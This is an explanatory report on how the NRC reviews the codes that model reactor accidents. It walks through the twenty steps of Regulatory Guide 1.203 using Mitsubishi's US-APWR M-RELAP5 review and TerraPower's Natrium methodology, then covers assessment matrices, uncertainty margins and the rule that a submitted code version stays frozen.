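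In **Step 3**, the developer identifies everything the model has to represent, starting with whole systems and working down to components, then to the substances and phases inside them (water, steam, other gases), their geometry (such as bubbles, droplets or a film on a wall), and finally the transfers of mass, momentum and energy. Lauben took this "hierarchical system decomposition" from an earlier NRC method for scaling experiments on severe accidents.

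The result is a list of requirements for the code's basic structure. In the US-APWR, for example, pressurised nitrogen drives water out of emergency tanks called accumulators, and once a tank is empty, nitrogen can enter the cooling system. A code that can handle only water and steam therefore lacks a basic capability that better correlations would not provide.

**Step 4** identifies and ranks the key phenomena, as in step 3 of CSAU. The product is a phenomena identification and ranking table. Experts divide the accident into periods, since a process may be decisive in one and irrelevant in the next, and judge how strongly each process affects the figure of merit. Mitsubishi used its own staff and independent experts, and divided the small-break accident into five periods:

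1. **Blowdown.** Water escapes through the break and the pressure falls. The reactor shuts down and emergency injection starts.
2. **Natural circulation.** Steam from the core condenses in the steam generator tubes, which removes heat, until steam fills the tubes and blocks the flow.
3. **Loop seal clearance.** Water collects in the U-shaped pipe between each steam generator and its pump. This plug, the loop seal, keeps steam from reaching the break. The steam pushes down the water level in the core, and may uncover part of the fuel, until it blows the plug out.
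4. **Boil-off.** If the break loses water faster than the injection systems replace it, the level in the core falls again.
5. **Core recovery.** Injected water covers the fuel once more.

The cladding temperature can peak during either loop seal clearance or boil-off. In Mitsubishi's calculations for cold-leg breaks, a hole 7.5 inches (19 cm) across gave the highest temperature during loop seal clearance, and a 1.0-square-foot hole gave the highest during boil-off.

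Mitsubishi listed nine phenomena or groups of phenomena as important. Three are enough to follow the remaining steps: heat transfer from fuel no longer covered by water, water holdup in the steam generators, and loop seal clearance. Water held up in the steam generators cannot drain back to the core, and its weight adds to the pressure that pushes the core's water level down.

The ranking determines how much effort each phenomenon gets later. NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), the section of the review plan published with the guide, calls for a relatively accurate model and a detailed assessment of important phenomena, and allows cruder models for those ranked lower. To guard against a wrong ranking, developers can vary the uncertain quantities once the code runs and revise the ranking if a supposedly minor phenomenon changes the cladding temperature.

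### Assessment base: steps 5 to 9

In **Step 5**, the developer sets objectives for the assessment base, the data that will be used to test the model, and writes a plan connecting the ranked phenomena to the kinds of test needed. Mitsubishi sent the NRC such a plan for comment in June 2007, a month before the full report. It attached a ranking table to explain its selection of tests, according to the covering letter of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *US-APWR M-RELAP5 Code Validation Plan (Preliminary)* (2007).

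Like CSAU, the review plan requires both separate effects and integral effects tests. It also calls for comparisons with exact mathematical solutions where they exist. Records from operating plants can only supplement the other evidence, because plant instruments rarely measure in enough detail to test a particular model.

**Step 6** is the scaling analysis. It identifies the ratios that must have the same value in a test and in the plant for the two to behave alike. These ratios have no units, so engineers can use them to compare facilities of very different sizes. The analysis works both from the top down, starting with the mass and energy balances of whole systems, and from the bottom up, starting with local processes.

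A simplified top-down example is the boiling-off of water in the core. Decay heat of power *Q* evaporates a mass *Qt*/*h* of water in a time *t*, where *h* is the heat needed to evaporate one kilogram. Dividing by *M*, the mass of water at the start, gives

Π = *Qt* / (*Mh*),

which is the fraction of the water that has boiled away. Suppose that a test facility has the plant's full height and pressure but one-fiftieth of its volume. If engineers also give it one-fiftieth of the power, *Q* and *M* shrink together and Π is the same in both at any given time. The water level then falls at the same speed in the facility as in the plant.

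A test facility can't match every ratio in the plant at once. A vessel of full height with one-fiftieth of the cross-section has about seven times as much wall area per litre of water (the square root of 50). If each square metre of wall loses heat at the same rate, the facility loses about seven times as much heat per litre as the plant. Engineers call such a mismatch a scaling distortion.

The hold-up of water in the steam generators needs bottom-up analysis. Steam rising through a pipe can slow or stop water that is trying to run down it, an effect called countercurrent flow limitation. A widely used correlation, which bears Wallis's own name, describes the strength of the steam flow by the ratio

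*j*\* = *j* √[ρ<sub>g</sub> / (*gD*(ρ<sub>f</sub> − ρ<sub>g</sub>))],

where *j* is the volume of steam flowing per second through each square metre of pipe, ρ<sub>g</sub> and ρ<sub>f</sub> are the densities of steam and water, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and *D* is the pipe's diameter. The correlation then gives the amount of water that can still drain down at each value of *j*\*. In a wider pipe, the same steam velocity gives a lower *j*\* and holds back less water. An engineer who carried over the velocity from a narrow test pipe, instead of *j*\*, would overestimate the hold-up in the plant.

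**Step 7** fills the assessment base. The developer looks for existing data and runs new experiments where they fall short. The 2005 review plan simply says that tests must be performed. A 2013 version for the mPower, a small reactor design, NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods*, requires tests only where existing knowledge and data are insufficient. Mitsubishi could draw mostly on older experiments, since the US-APWR has the same general layout as a Westinghouse plant with four loops:

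- For uncovered fuel, it used tests on a bundle of electrically heated rods at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in the Thermal Hydraulic Test Facility (THTF).
- For water hold-up, it used the full-scale Upper Plenum Test Facility (UPTF) in Germany, and the Dukler experiment, in which air and water flowed through a vertical tube.
- For loop seal clearance, it used an integral test in Japan's Large Scale Test Facility (LSTF), which simulated a break with 5% of the cold leg's cross-section.

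In **Step 8**, the developer evaluates the distortions in the integral tests and checks whether the results of the separate effects tests carry over to full size. From this, the developer estimates how far each test's results apply to the plant. One distortion to estimate would be the extra heat loss in a narrow facility.

**Step 9** is to determine the uncertainty of the measurements. Mitsubishi's report, for instance, analyzes instrument errors at the THTF. If a thermometer may be wrong by 20 degrees, a 15-degree difference between its reading and the calculation does not show that the code is wrong, and a match to within one degree would be equally weak evidence that the code is that accurate.

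### Model development: steps 10 to 12

**Step 10** produces a development plan that covers the design of the code, programming standards, documentation, quality assurance and configuration control. The plan comes before the programming because a developer cannot easily reconstruct later which version produced which result. Wolf had found this problem at Yankee Atomic, where engineers could no longer repeat some of their older calculations.

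**Step 11** establishes the structure of the evaluation model. Mitsubishi chose RELAP5-3D, a late version of RELAP5, because it was mature and engineers had already applied it to most of the relevant experiments. The company named its modified version M-RELAP5. The report describes the structure under six headings: systems and components, constituents and phases, field equations, closure relations, numerical methods, and additional features such as trips and controls. These headings largely correspond to the requirements from step 3, so a reviewer can check whether the code covers each requirement. The field equations are the conservation equations for mass, momentum and energy, which the NRC review plan describes as mathematically exact within the assumptions used to derive them.

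**Step 12** develops or incorporates the closure relations. A simple one is Newton's law of cooling, which gives the heat flowing from each square metre of a hot surface into a fluid as

*q* = *k*(*T*<sub>surface</sub> − *T*<sub>fluid</sub>).

The coefficient *k* comes from experiments. The review plan uses Newton's law to show how a closure relation can limit where a whole model is valid. The law leaves out heat transfer by radiation, so a code that relies on it alone is valid only where radiation is unimportant, even though the code's field equations hold much more widely. Uncovered fuel can become hot enough for radiation to matter, so this restriction is relevant to the small-break example.

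Some of Mitsubishi's additions met the requirements of Appendix K, such as the prescribed treatments of decay heat, the reaction between cladding and steam, and the flow through the break. The other addition represented a new component, the US-APWR's "advanced accumulator", which uses no pump and injects water quickly at first, then more slowly. RELAP5-3D had no suitable model for it, so Mitsubishi fitted an equation for its flow to tests of a half-scale, full-height model, put the equation into M-RELAP5, and checked the code against the same tests.

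### The closure relations: steps 13 to 15

The fourth element assesses the finished model. It starts with the individual closure relations, because errors can cancel in a test of the whole system.

In **Step 13**, the developer determines the pedigree and applicability of each closure relation. This means recording its physical basis, the data behind it, and the range of conditions in which it is valid, then comparing that range with the conditions in the accident. This kind of check could have caught Yankee Atomic's misuse of the Alb-Chambre correlation, but only if somebody had also looked at how the engineers used it.

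**Step 14** tests the accuracy of the closure relations by simulating the separate effects tests with the code. As in CSAU, the nodes and code options should match those of the plant model. For uncovered fuel, Mitsubishi compared M-RELAP5 with the THTF measurements at different heights along the rods. The comparison covered the share of steam in the mixture, the rods' surface temperature, the steam temperature and the heat transfer coefficient.

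Comparing all four is much more informative than comparing the rod temperature alone. A code that made the steam too hot and the heat transfer too strong could still give the right rod temperature, but it could then be wrong for the plant, where the two errors may not cancel. This is why the review plan requires developers to compare all important measured variables. Mitsubishi concluded that M-RELAP5 predicted the THTF results reasonably well.

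**Step 15** assesses whether the closure relations remain valid at the plant's scale. For the water hold-up model, the UPTF's full-size pipes removed most of the doubt about diameter, but the test pressures were lower than the plant's. Mitsubishi's calculations of the UPTF tests were for 3 and 15 bar, and Dukler's data came from air and water at atmospheric pressure. During natural circulation in the US-APWR, the pressure is close to that of the secondary side, and in most small breaks it is still above the 600 psia (41 bar) at which the accumulators begin to inject.

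Steam is several times denser at these pressures than in the tests, so the developer depends on *j*\* to account correctly for density as well as diameter. That assumption may be reasonable, since the ratio has a physical basis, but it needs its own evidence. In Step 15, the developer determines whether each closure relation of this kind applies at plant conditions or needs a correction or an allowance for error.

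### The whole model: steps 16 to 20

In **Step 16**, the developer turns to the complete model and examines whether the field equations can represent the important processes and whether the numerical method solves them accurately enough. M-RELAP5 represents the plant as a network of one-dimensional volumes joined by flow paths. This describes a long pipe reasonably well, but the developer has to justify it for a wide vessel in which water may move sideways.

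To check the numerical method, Mitsubishi repeated calculations with different time steps and found that the errors were small. This kind of test shows that the computer is solving the equations properly but not that they are the right equations, which is why step 16 covers both.

**Step 17** compares the plant's actual hardware with the parts available in the code to determine whether the model can simulate the plant's systems and components. In the US-APWR, the emergency pumps inject water directly into the downcomer, while the accumulators inject into the cold legs, so the model needs suitable nodes in both places.

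**Step 18** checks how well the code predicts interactions between components by using it to simulate integral tests. For the 5% break in the LSTF, Mitsubishi judged that M-RELAP5 predicted loop seal clearance and water hold-up "excellently". This test exercises the closure relations together because the amount of water in the steam generators affects the pressure on the core, which helps to determine how far the core's water level falls before the loop seal clears, and therefore how much of the fuel is cooled only by steam.

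In **Step 19**, the developer compares results from different facilities to find size-related errors in the integrated calculations and in the data. If the difference between calculation and measurement grows or shrinks with facility size and has no other explanation, either the code or the experiments may have a scaling problem. TRAC had shown such a trend in the bypass experiments used for CSAU.

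Mitsubishi could not make this comparison in its 2007 report, which had only one integral test. The report also had no chapter on scaling. The company submitted a separate scaling analysis in 2009 and revised it in 2010 after questions from the NRC. NRC staff then examined scaling in each of the five periods of the accident.

**Step 20** determines the biases and uncertainties of the evaluation model. At the meeting in 2000, Kress asked where this calculation appeared in Lauben's new outline, and Lauben found that he had left it off the slide. For a best-estimate LOCA model, step 20 produces the uncertainty estimate that the NRC designed CSAU to provide.

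An Appendix K model, such as Mitsubishi's, does not need a calculation of the code's uncertainty. Mitsubishi instead cited evidence that the code's predictions erred on the safe side. For example, in another series of tests at Oak Ridge, M-RELAP5 was conservative about how well rising water cooled and rewetted hot rods.

### Going back

The adequacy decision follows step 20. If the model is adequate for its stated purpose, the developer can use it to analyse the plant. Otherwise, the developer returns to the element where the problem arose, corrects it, and repeats the assessments that the correction affects. The developer returns to step 12 for a poor closure relation, step 7 for missing data, and step 4 for a phenomenon the experts overlooked. An overlooked phenomenon may require new tests as well as a new model.

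Lauben told the committee that developers should ask about adequacy throughout the process, and that he had put the question at the end of his diagram only because he could not put it everywhere. He also gave an example in which the fault was in the reactor. The AP600 has valves that lower the pressure in stages, so that water can flow in from tanks without pumps. Analysis showed that the fourth stage had too little capacity, so the designers had to change the plant.

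Mitsubishi did much of its backtracking during the NRC's review, when the staff sent seven rounds of questions. The company added LSTF tests with breaks of 10% and 17%, and another separate effects test on the flooding of hot fuel. It also added integral tests from LOFT, a small nuclear reactor in Idaho built for accident experiments, and from Semiscale, a smaller facility with electric heaters. The NRC had required developers to check small-break codes against these two facilities since the Three Mile Island accident. With these additions, Mitsubishi could compare results from three facilities of different sizes in step 19.

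The review took almost six years. Mitsubishi submitted its method in July 2007, and the NRC released its *Final Topical Report Safety Evaluation for the US-APWR Topical Report MUAP-07013-P(R2)* (2013) in May 2013. The evaluation covered only small-break analyses of the US-APWR. A developer would have to return to step 1 to use M-RELAP5 for another reactor or kind of accident, although the graded approach would let it reuse any evidence that still applied.

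## Assessment matrices and the adequacy decision for a new kind of reactor

Mitsubishi could test its small-break model against decades of experiments on water-cooled reactors. TerraPower, an American company building a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, has fewer suitable tests, and no plant of its design has ever run. Both companies had to organise their evidence in an assessment matrix, which shows where a code has experimental support and where it has none. The NRC then has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

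### Building the matrix

Each row of an assessment matrix is an important phenomenon, and each column is a test. A mark means that the developer will compare the code with that test's measurements of that phenomenon. Three of Mitsubishi's phenomena and its four original tests give this small matrix:

| Phenomenon | THTF (separate effects) | UPTF (separate effects) | Dukler (separate effects) | LSTF, 5% break (integral effects) |
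|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat transfer from uncovered fuel | ● | | | ○ |
| Water hold-up in the steam generators | | ● | ● | ● |
| Loop seal clearance | | | | ● |

A filled circle marks a direct comparison. An open circle marks a phenomenon that affects the test result but is not the test's main subject.

Each row shows how much evidence supports the code's treatment of one phenomenon. In this matrix, the evidence for loop seal clearance comes from one test at one facility, so good agreement between the code and the test might be peculiar to that facility. Mitsubishi added more integral tests during the NRC's review.

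A mark in an assessment matrix does not show whether the test covered the right conditions. The UPTF tests, for instance, ran at lower pressures than the plant's. The NRC's reviewers therefore check that the developer has tested every closure relation over the full range of conditions in the accident. This check covers even the tables that supply the density of water and steam, because a small error in density can grow when the code passes it to a calculation of the chain reaction.

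Tests need to cover combinations of variables as well as the range of each one. Suppose one set of tests has low pressure and fast flow, and another has high pressure and slow flow. Together they span the full ranges of pressure and flow, but no test has both high pressure and fast flow. If the accident has both, the code is extrapolating. Developers look for such gaps by describing the tests and the plant with the same dimensionless ratios, such as *j*\*, and checking that the tests surround the plant's expected behaviour.

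### Grades of agreement

Once the calculations are done, the developer has to judge how well each one matches its test. Engineers commonly use four grades:

- **Excellent.** The code predicts all the trends correctly, and its results nearly always lie within the uncertainty of the measurements.
- **Reasonable.** The code predicts the main trends correctly. Its results often lie outside the measurement uncertainty, but close to it.
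- **Minimal.** The code gets some important trends wrong, or some of its results lie far outside the measurement uncertainty. A user could draw wrong conclusions from it.
- **Insufficient.** The code gets the main trends wrong, and most of its results lie outside the measurement uncertainty.

For example, suppose the measured cladding temperature in a test peaks at 800 °C, give or take 20 °C. A calculated curve that follows the measured one and peaks at 790 °C would be excellent. One with the right shape that peaks at 835 °C would probably be reasonable. A curve that peaks at 900 °C, long after the real cladding began to cool, would be minimal at best.

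For highly ranked phenomena, the usual minimum under Regulatory Guide 1.203 is reasonable agreement between code predictions and test data, according to the NRC evaluation included in TerraPower's *Design Basis Accident Methodology for In-Vessel Events without Radiological Release* (2025). The boundary between "reasonable" and "minimal" agreement matters most because a code that falls below it has to change. But the grades do not specify how close the predictions must be to the data, so two competent engineers could disagree about whether the same curve shows reasonable or minimal agreement.

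### The right answer for the wrong reasons

Good agreement on the figure of merit can be misleading. The NRC's review plan gives an example from the CSAU study of a large break. The code predicted the peak cladding temperature during reflood well but did not accurately predict the core void fraction, the share of the coolant's volume that is steam. The void fraction determines how much water is in the core to cool the fuel, so a code that gets it wrong and still gets the right temperature must contain another error that offsets the first.

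Newton's law of cooling shows how such compensating errors work. Rearranged, it gives the surface temperature of a heated rod as

*T*<sub>surface</sub> = *T*<sub>steam</sub> + *q*/*k*.

Suppose the heat flow *q* in a test is 20,000 watts per square metre, the steam is at 600 °C, and the true coefficient *k* is 100 watts per square metre per degree. The surface is then at 600 + 20,000/100 = 800 °C. A faulty code that overestimates the steam temperature by 100 degrees and doubles the coefficient also calculates a surface temperature of 700 + 20,000/200 = 800 °C.

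If the plant's fuel gives off twice as much heat per square metre and everything else stays the same, the true temperature is 600 + 400 = 1,000 °C, but the code calculates 700 + 200 = 900 °C. Underestimating the temperature by 100 °C is dangerous, and the test did not reveal the error. Comparing steam temperatures would have revealed it.

Compensating errors can arise by accident or from tuning, in which engineers adjust a code's constants or options until its results match a test. Some adjustment is legitimate. TerraPower, for instance, plans to set the coefficients for its heat exchangers from the supplier's design details and from separate effects tests, which isolate the process that the coefficients describe. An engineer who adjusted the same coefficients to better match an integral test could be correcting for an error elsewhere in the code.

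The NRC's reviewers therefore confirm that the developer chose each code option because it suits the accident, and not merely to improve the match with test data. If a code predicts the main result well but its causes poorly, they treat this as a likely sign of tuning. Comparing the code with similar tests in facilities of different sizes also helps, because errors that cancel at one scale often stop cancelling at another.

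### Machine-learned closure relations

Some researchers want to replace closure relations with machine-learned models, such as neural networks. These are flexible functions with many adjustable constants, which a computer tunes to fit experimental data. A neural network is an extreme case of a correlation that comes straight from data without any physical model. The NRC already tells reviewers to take special care over the valid range of such correlations.

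Gaps in the assessment matrix are more serious for a neural network than for a model based on Newton's law of cooling. A model based on that law will at least predict no heat flow between a surface and steam at the same temperature. A neural network may predict some heat flow there when used outside the conditions on which it was trained, unless its developers build the rule in.

The developers also have to keep their training data separate from their test data, and a random split separates them poorly. If they hold back every tenth measurement from an experiment, the network has still been trained on almost identical conditions, so success shows only that it can interpolate between nearby measurements. Holding back all the data from one facility is a harder test, and closer to how engineers would use the network on a full-size plant.

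A network that passes this test still has to go through the integral tests, because the closure relation it replaced may have contained an error that offset another error elsewhere in the code. In that case, a more accurate replacement could make the whole calculation less accurate.

### Uncertainty and margin

The accuracy a code needs depends on the design margin, which is the distance between the code's result and the limit. In a licensing calculation, the NRC requires the combined uncertainty of the code and of its application to the plant to be smaller than this margin.

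Suppose that a best-estimate calculation gives a peak cladding temperature of 1,750 °F. The limit is 2,200 °F, so the margin is 450 °F. Comparisons with tests suggest, at the 95% level, that the code may be up to 250 °F too low. Uncertainty about the state of the plant, such as the condition of its fuel, could add up to 200 °F. If the two are independent, large errors in both are unlikely to coincide, and the analyst may combine them as

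√(250² + 200²) ≈ 320 °F.

This is less than 450 °F, so the result is acceptable. But suppose that the scaling analysis then reveals a bias of 100 °F that the analyst has to add separately, as in CSAU. The total becomes

1,750 + 100 + 320 = 2,170 °F,

which passes by only 30 °F. If the analyst could not show that the two uncertainties were independent and simply added them, the total would be 2,300 °F, and the plant would fail. The decision would depend on a judgement about statistics, with no change to the code or the tests.

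If the calculated temperature were 1,200 °F, the same plant would pass easily by either method. A crude model can be adequate for an accident that stays far from the limit, which is why the NRC sets no single standard of accuracy for all models.

For accidents other than LOCAs, the NRC usually accepts "suitably conservative" inputs instead of a full uncertainty calculation. The developer has to show that the whole calculation is conservative, because a cautious assumption in one part may not make up for an optimistic one in another.

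### A matrix for the Natrium reactor

TerraPower's Natrium design takes this conservative route. The first plant will be in Kemmerer, Wyoming, and will produce 345 megawatts of electricity, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026). Its core sits in a large pool of liquid sodium. Pumps push sodium from the cold part of the pool through the core and into the hot part. Heat exchangers then transfer the heat to a second sodium circuit, which passes it to molten salt. The salt stores the heat until the plant needs it to generate electricity.

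If the normal cooling systems fail after a shutdown, outside air cools the reactor by flowing past its exterior in a natural draft. This system needs no power, moving parts or operators. The sodium carries heat from the core by natural circulation, in which hot fluid rises and cooler fluid sinks.

The emergency cooling rule, 10 CFR 50.46, applies only to water-cooled reactors. Another regulation, 10 CFR 50.43(e), covers designs that differ significantly from those reactors. It requires enough data on the design's safety features to assess the analytical tools over a sufficient range of conditions, including certain accidents. TerraPower therefore needs such data, as well as a plausible code, to license its plant.

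TerraPower's method covers accidents in the reactor vessel that do not release radioactivity. The company chose three to represent the group: a loss of outside power, which stops the pumps; the withdrawal of a control rod at power, which speeds up the chain reaction; and a loss of the normal means of removing heat. It also chose three figures of merit:

- The temperature at the centre of the fuel must stay below 1,080 °C, because above that the uranium may form a mixture with iron that melts easily.
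- The sodium must not boil in the core, since boiling can speed up the chain reaction.
- The cladding may not stay too hot for too long. The permitted time depends on the temperature.

The company's staff ranked the phenomena for two of the accidents, and an outside panel later ranked them for all three. TerraPower combined the five tables by taking the highest importance and the lowest state of knowledge that anyone had given each phenomenon. This left 16 highly ranked phenomena.

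TerraPower calculates the accidents with SAS4A/SASSYS-1, a code from Argonne National Laboratory to which it has added three closure relations. The code cannot handle boiling sodium, which is acceptable because the method excludes boiling. Its one-dimensional equations are a greater concern, because hot and cold sodium may settle in layers in the pool when the pumps stop, and a one-dimensional code cannot represent this properly. TerraPower is using more detailed fluid simulations to design suitable experiments, but it does not count the simulations as evidence that the code is right.

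TerraPower has kept its full matrix out of the public version of the report as a trade secret. The public text still gives enough detail to reconstruct part of it:

| Phenomenon | New tests planned | Existing data |
|---|---|---|
| Natural circulation of sodium | One integral test | EBR-II and Phénix reactors; STELLA-2 facility |
| Mixing and layering in the hot pool | Separate effects test | Not a sufficient substitute |
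| Air cooling of the reactor vessel | Several separate effects tests | Some, but less than TerraPower needs |
| Heat transfer in sodium heat exchangers | Separate effects tests | SADHANA and STELLA-1 facilities |
| Effect of temperature on the chain reaction | None | EBR-II and FFTF reactors |

Evidence for the last row has to come from sodium reactors that have already run, because the planned integral test will use electric heaters and so will have no chain reaction to measure.

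The best-known of these reactors are EBR-II, which operated from 1964 to 1994, and the Fast Flux Test Facility (FFTF), which operated from 1982 to 1992, both in the United States. In one EBR-II test, SHRT-17, operators shut down the reactor and cut the power to all its sodium pumps at the same time, and natural circulation cooled the core. The NRC found this test similar to a loss of outside power at Natrium. In another, SHRT-45R, operators switched off the main pumps and disabled the automatic shutdown. The chain reaction slowed by itself as the reactor heated up, until little more than decay heat remained.

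TerraPower sorts such data into three categories according to how much weight they can bear. Category 1 covers tests with the right geometry and phenomena for Natrium, and includes only facilities designed to match the plant with little distortion. Category 2 covers data from fluids with sufficiently similar properties. Category 3 covers tests with similar phenomena that occur in a similar order and on a similar timescale. Data from EBR-II, FFTF and the French reactor Phénix fall into category 3. They can show that the code handles the right kind of event, but not that it is accurate for Natrium's own pools and heat exchangers.

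TerraPower counts its evidence as complete only if it includes at least one category 1 integral test and any category 1 separate effects tests that the highly ranked phenomena require. When it wrote the report, it had none of these tests, but it was planning the integral test and four sets of separate effects tests, which would cover eight of the phenomena.

TerraPower could not establish whether the four old EBR-II tests it selected had been run under a documented quality assurance programme, and none of them has quantified measurement uncertainties. The missing uncertainties weaken any grade the code receives on these tests, because "excellent" and "reasonable" both depend on them. TerraPower plans to fill this gap partly with engineering judgement, and the NRC accepted that plan.

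TerraPower also keeps two matrices, one for developing closure relations and the other for judging the finished model. Regulatory Guide 1.203 does not explicitly require this separation. The NRC accepted it because the company will test its closure relations against the data in the second matrix as well as the experiments used to develop them.

### What the NRC approved

TerraPower submitted the method in September 2023, and the NRC approved it in April 2025. What the agency approved was largely a plan. According to the evaluation, TerraPower had fully addressed 8 of the 20 steps in Regulatory Guide 1.203. However, the NRC's own list of unfinished steps contains 13, which leaves only 7:

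| Part of the process | Finished | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 to 4 | |
| Assessment base | 5 | 6 to 9 |
| Model development | 10 and 11 | 12 |
| Adequacy assessment | | 13 to 20 |

TerraPower had decided what the model must do, selected a code and made a plan for developing it. It had not completed the scaling analysis or any step that compares the finished model with experiments. For each unfinished step, NRC staff accepted the approach but made no finding on how well TerraPower had carried it out. TerraPower had also not made the adequacy decision, which it intends to do after all the other steps.

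The NRC set two limits on the use of the method. The first restricts it to the Natrium design and fuel described in the report, and to the specified kinds of accident. Anyone who departs from these must show that the NRC's conclusions still hold. The second requires an applicant to show that the 13 steps, and some unfinished sensitivity studies, have been completed "to a state that is appropriate for the intended licensing application".

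The second limit lets the standard rise as the project advances. A construction permit allows a company to build a plant but not operate it, and the rules allow for some technical questions to remain open at that stage. Applicants must identify the systems that still need research and development, as NRC staff noted in a draft review of the Kemmerer application. The ACRS supported the permit in November 2025. In its letter, published by the NRC, it listed matters that needed special attention before an operating licence, including tests of the passive cooling design, evaluation of uncertainties and the size of the safety margins.

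The NRC issued the permit on March 9, 2026, and construction had officially begun by late April. TerraPower expects to apply for an operating licence in 2027 or early 2028, according to WyoFile, a Wyoming news site.

The plant cannot run until the NRC has judged the finished analysis, so this arrangement does not expose the public to an untested reactor. The main risk in the meantime is financial, because TerraPower may have to alter a partly built plant, or run it at lower power, if the tests show that the code has overestimated the air cooling. Westinghouse was still designing the AP600 when it found that the valves were too small, so the correction was much cheaper. Reviewers could also feel pressure to accept a marginal result once a plant is half built, which is a good reason to agree on acceptance criteria before the tests.

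TerraPower's plan requires the company to define acceptance criteria for each test problem in advance and to justify leaving any significant feature untested. The company also lists limits on the method in its own report. This matters because the Maine Yankee case showed that a restriction that appears only in the NRC's evaluation may not bind later users.

### Whether "adequate" needs a threshold

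The temperature limits are exact, but no rule specifies how much evidence makes an evaluation model adequate. Engineers have to judge which phenomena matter, whether an old test applies to a new plant, and whether agreement is close enough. *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (Lin and Dinh, 2020) argues that CSAU and EMDAP leave these judgements largely implicit. The test data may be objective, but a reader cannot easily see how experts got from the data to their decision, or whether they would treat similar evidence the same way next time.

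They propose writing the judgements down as probabilities. For a given accident, they divide a model's predictive capability into levels and assign a degree of belief to each. The belief depends on how well the model matched its tests and on how applicable those tests are, given their scale, physics and data quality. A Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, combines these judgements and updates the result when new evidence arrives.

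A simplified calculation shows the idea. Suppose that experts start with a 50% belief that a model is adequate. They think an adequate model would match a certain test 90% of the time, and an inadequate one 30% of the time, perhaps through compensating errors. If the model matches the test, Bayes' theorem gives

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

A more demanding test, which an inadequate model would match only 10% of the time, would raise the belief to 90%. The calculation shows why a test on closely matched equipment should count for more than an easy one. The result also depends heavily on the starting belief. If the experts had begun at 20%, a match on the first test would have raised their belief to only 43%.

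Lin and Dinh acknowledge that nobody can know such starting beliefs precisely. They recommend repeating the calculation with a range of plausible values and trusting the result only if it changes little. They also report a criticism that their way of combining the adequacy result with the model's predictions is arbitrary, which casts doubt on their claim to reduce uncertainty. They reply that a crude method is acceptable at an early stage and that later evidence can improve it. They demonstrated the method on a simulation of floodwater striking structures, so it is far from a complete reactor evaluation model.

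Defenders of the present approach can point out that the NRC checks expert judgement. In its review plan (NRC), the agency acknowledges that early rankings can be subjective and calls for developers to revise them as they get results from experiments and calculations. Reviewers confirm that independent experts have examined the model at key stages, and may run their own calculations to check a ranking or an uncertainty estimate. A single numerical threshold would also be hard to defend, since a 50-degree error may be trivial in one accident and decisive in another.

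A threshold for adequacy would not remove the need for judgement either, because someone would still have to decide how certain to be that it had been met. The same question came up at the ACRS meeting in May 2000, in a session on equipment checks that a plant had missed. The committee's chairman, Dana Powers, asked about a proposal to screen such cases by their calculated risk. He wanted to know whether a plant had to be 99% or 50% certain that the risk was below the cut-off. According to the NRC's transcript, the industry's representative, Biff Bradley, could not answer.

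Lin and Dinh's criticism is therefore strongest on openness. With probabilities, a reviewer could see which expert judgement to challenge and how much the decision depends on it, though the judgements could still be wrong. Boyack and colleagues defended expert judgement in CSAU because it was recorded and open to outside review. That defence only partly applies to Natrium. The NRC's staff could examine the full rankings and test plans, but TerraPower has withheld many of them from the public, so outside experts cannot check the choices on which the matrix depends.

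## The frozen-version rule and NuScale's changing code

When the NRC finds an evaluation model adequate, it relies on comparisons between test data and the results of one version of the code. If the developer later edits the code, those comparisons no longer describe the version in use. The NRC therefore expects developers to freeze the version they submit. NuScale Power made this rule harder to apply in 2024, when it replaced its LOCA code in the middle of a review.

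### What has to stay the same

In Standard Review Plan 15.0.2, the NRC defines a frozen model as one whose codes and input decks "remain unchanged (and under configuration control) throughout a safety analysis". Freezing the model is meant to make the final results consistent and let reviewers trace how the developer obtained them.

An input deck is the file that describes a plant or test facility to the code. For a code such as RELAP5, it lists the nodes, the flow paths between them, the friction in each path, the valve settings and the conditions at the start of the accident. The definition has to include the input deck because an input, such as Yankee Atomic's loss coefficient of 600, can change the answer as much as the program can.

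Under this definition, the developer must run all assessment calculations with the frozen version it submitted, and the NRC's reviewers check that they all came from a single version. The developer must also use the same code options (settings that select among the code's built-in models and correlations) for the tests as for the plant calculations.

The single-version rule prevents a developer from combining the best results of several versions. For example, version A might match tests 1 and 2 but fail test 3, while version B matches tests 2 and 3 but fails test 1. Without the rule, the developer could take each result from whichever version did better and report three good matches, although neither version can produce all three.

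An old error in RELAP5 shows why a code's input options matter too. In January 1992, the NRC warned that one version, RELAP5/MOD3, had an error in its energy conservation equation. Idaho National Laboratory, which develops RELAP5, corrected the code, but analysts must set a flag in the input deck to apply the correction. Two analysts with identical copies of the program could therefore calculate different amounts of energy leaving the reactor if only one of them set the flag. More than thirty years later, the staff reviewing NuScale's code, a descendant of RELAP5, checked that flag wherever the model had a break or an orifice, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

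A developer may depart from the single-version rule and use results from another version if it justifies them case by case. The NRC is cautious about this because "even 'small' changes to the evaluation model can have unintended consequences" for results that nobody expected to change.

Reactor codes are prone to such surprises because the quantities they calculate affect one another at every time step. The flow through the break affects the pressure, the pressure affects how fast the water boils, and the boiling affects the flow through the break. The codes also contain thresholds. For example, a valve opens at a set pressure, or the code switches to another correlation when bubbles merge into larger pockets of steam. A calculated value that falls just short of a threshold in one version may cross it in the next.

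The NRC kept these rules when it adapted the review plan for the mPower reactor in 2013.

### Configuration control and quality assurance

A frozen version is useful only if the developer can prove which version was frozen. The NRC requires developers to maintain their codes under a quality assurance programme that meets Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, the agency's general quality assurance regulation for nuclear plants. For a code, the programme must cover at least design control, document control, software configuration control and testing, and corrective action.

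Suppose an engineer finds a mistake in the code's equation for condensing steam. The engineer reports the error, and the corrective action procedure requires someone to find out which analyses it affects. A programmer writes a correction, and design control requires another qualified person to check it. Configuration control gives the corrected code a new version number, records who changed what, and keeps the old version so that engineers can reproduce earlier results. Testing shows whether the correction works and whether anything else has changed. Finally, document control ensures that the manuals describe the new version.

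Wolf had found several of these controls missing at Yankee Atomic. The NRC also expects documentation that a qualified engineer can understand without asking its author.

The programme also has to control how people use the code. Developers must train the analysts as well as the programmers. The NRC's reviewers check that the code stops with an error message if a required input is missing or outside the acceptable range. A developer may have an independent person check the inputs instead of relying on the code to do it.

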